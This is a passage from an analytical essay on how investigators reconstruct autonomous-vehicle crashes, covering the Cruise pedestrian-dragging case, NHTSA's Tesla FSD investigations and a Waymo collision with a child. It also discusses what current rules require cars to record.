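In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's response, and published the review with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors.

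Exponent found that the taxi's software had correctly classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software checked these paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own route, not with each other.

After the Nissan hit her, the software labelled her a "pedestrian" only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi still braked because it had detected "occupied space" ahead. Losing the label did less harm than in Tempe because Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent label did not contribute to the taxi's behaviour after the impact.

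The software worked out which side of the taxi had been hit from the woman's last tracked position, which was wrong. Just before impact, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. This triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane rather than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map placed the lane's edge elsewhere, and it moved off again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

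One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. The taxi stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which put it into a fault mode without the software having to recognize a person. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

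Exponent concluded that the taxi's first impact with the woman might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, since the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before impact. Exponent also argued that a reasonable human driver would probably not have stopped in time. Koopman replies that the taxi had tracked a pedestrian stuck in traffic a few feet away, which was already a warning, and that its software should not have "forgotten" someone a car had just hit.

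Readers can't fully check either argument because Cruise left confidential business information out of the public version of Exponent's analysis, including much of the account of how the software interpreted the impact.

As in Tempe, engineers could use the named record to trace the behaviour to particular entries and rules. Cruise updated its software and recalled 950 vehicles. According to the recall summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the defect was that the taxi could try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

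Detailed logs didn't make Cruise transparent to its regulators, who still needed the company to tell them what to look for before they could audit the crash. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging. In meetings that day with NHTSA and California's motor vehicle department, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but they didn't mention it aloud. Connection problems may have kept officials from following the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

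### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise. Tesla's release notes from early 2024 describe a single end-to-end network for city driving that replaced most of the hand-written code. FSD is therefore the main example of a largely end-to-end system on public roads. However, US regulators have mostly examined it by investigating possible defects across millions of cars, rather than by reconstructing individual crashes.

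The longest-running of these investigations began in October 2024, when NHTSA asked whether FSD could detect and respond to hazards in poor visibility. It covers both FSD Beta and its successor, FSD (Supervised), so some of the crashes may have involved software that predates the end-to-end network. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and this step typically precedes a recall.

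The agency had by then linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* quotes the agency's finding that in several crashes FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Tesla's analysis indicated that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

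Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different faults. In Tempe, the table of labels showed which fault had occurred, but the quoted sentence does not. Different crashes may have involved different faults, or NHTSA may have more detail than it has published. The wording also suggests that FSD keeps some record of the vehicles ahead, in which case it isn't a pure end-to-end policy and Tesla may hold named data that outsiders don't have. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

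NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations, such as driving through red lights. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), estimates that 2.9 million cars have FSD. That December, NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess whether FSD can accurately detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them appropriately.

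When an automated car runs a red light, the fault may lie in perception or in planning. If the car had stored an entry for the colour of the light and acted on it, an engineer could check that entry to tell which. An entry of "green" would point to perception, and an entry of "red" would point to the planner. With an end-to-end network, an engineer would have to probe the activations or edit the recorded images and run the network again.

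NHTSA (2026) extended part of Tesla's January deadline for supplying the information to 23 February, partly because of the holidays. CBT News reports that Tesla had also told the agency it needed to review thousands of records by hand to find relevant incidents. A log that listed each red light and the car's response could make this search much faster. But sorting through records is slow for many reasons, so the delay is only weak evidence about the network's design.

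Late reporting and confidentiality were also obstacles, unrelated to how the network represents a scene. NHTSA noted in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. When the agency asked about Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, Tesla requested confidential treatment for its answers, and there was no public version, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

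Public information about individual crashes is also sparse. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the public version is partly redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found similar redactions in federal records that November. Neither article establishes whether the cars were using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. There appears to be no published second-by-second account of what FSD had detected before any of these crashes.

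### A child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from March, also lacks perception data. It covers a crash on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. The report gives the car's speed as 17 mph and describes how it braked.

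That account relies on video from a school security camera and the car's own cameras. It omits when the software first detected the child, how it labelled the child and what path it predicted. Those facts would show whether the car could have braked earlier. The agency has not yet determined the cause. It published the full table for the Tempe crash about twenty months afterwards, so it may still publish the perception data for this one.

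### Comparing designs through crashes

The published accounts of the Uber and Cruise crashes are far more detailed than those of the Tesla crashes. The named perception states in Uber's and Cruise's systems may not be the reason, because the cases also differ in how they were investigated and how much the companies disclosed. Uber took part in a federal reconstruction of one crash and gave investigators its data. Cruise published its review after losing its permit. In its Tesla investigations, NHTSA looks for defects across a fleet, and Tesla has kept many of its answers confidential. A perception system whose states were all named could be just as opaque to the public if its maker withheld the logs.

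Crash reports also can't show how often a design fails. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The software may often have changed a pedestrian's label without causing harm. The report doesn't count these cases, and crash investigators have no reason to record when a readable label helped an engineer fix a fault before anyone was hurt.

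The cases are better evidence about mechanisms. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes show that investigators can trace a named state to a specific rule or a wrong entry, and that the rules a system applies to named states can be dangerous.

For a fair comparison, investigators would need the same access to an end-to-end car, including its sensor recordings and the exact network that was driving. They could then erase a pedestrian from the images and rerun the network, as Manalu and colleagues did with a stopped truck. They could test any written reasons the same way.

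### What the rules require cars to record

Current rules don't generally require cars to store named perception states. The US federal standard for event data recorders covers measurements such as speed and braking in the seconds around a crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, but not to log what those systems detected. UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to automated lane keeping, requires cars to record events such as the system switching on, prompting the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre.

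California's law on autonomous vehicles comes closest to what an investigator needs. It requires a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but it doesn't require storing the labels or predicted paths computed from that data. The labels in the Tempe table were available because Uber's engineers had chosen to log them.

If regulators required manufacturers to preserve the sensor data and the exact software version, investigators could replay a crash and change one thing at a time, whether the car used explicit concepts or an end-to-end network. In the Tempe case, they could have removed the bicycle from the recorded data and checked whether the software then labelled the woman a pedestrian. If regulators instead required every car to log a list of named objects, a manufacturer could comply with a list that has no influence on the driving.
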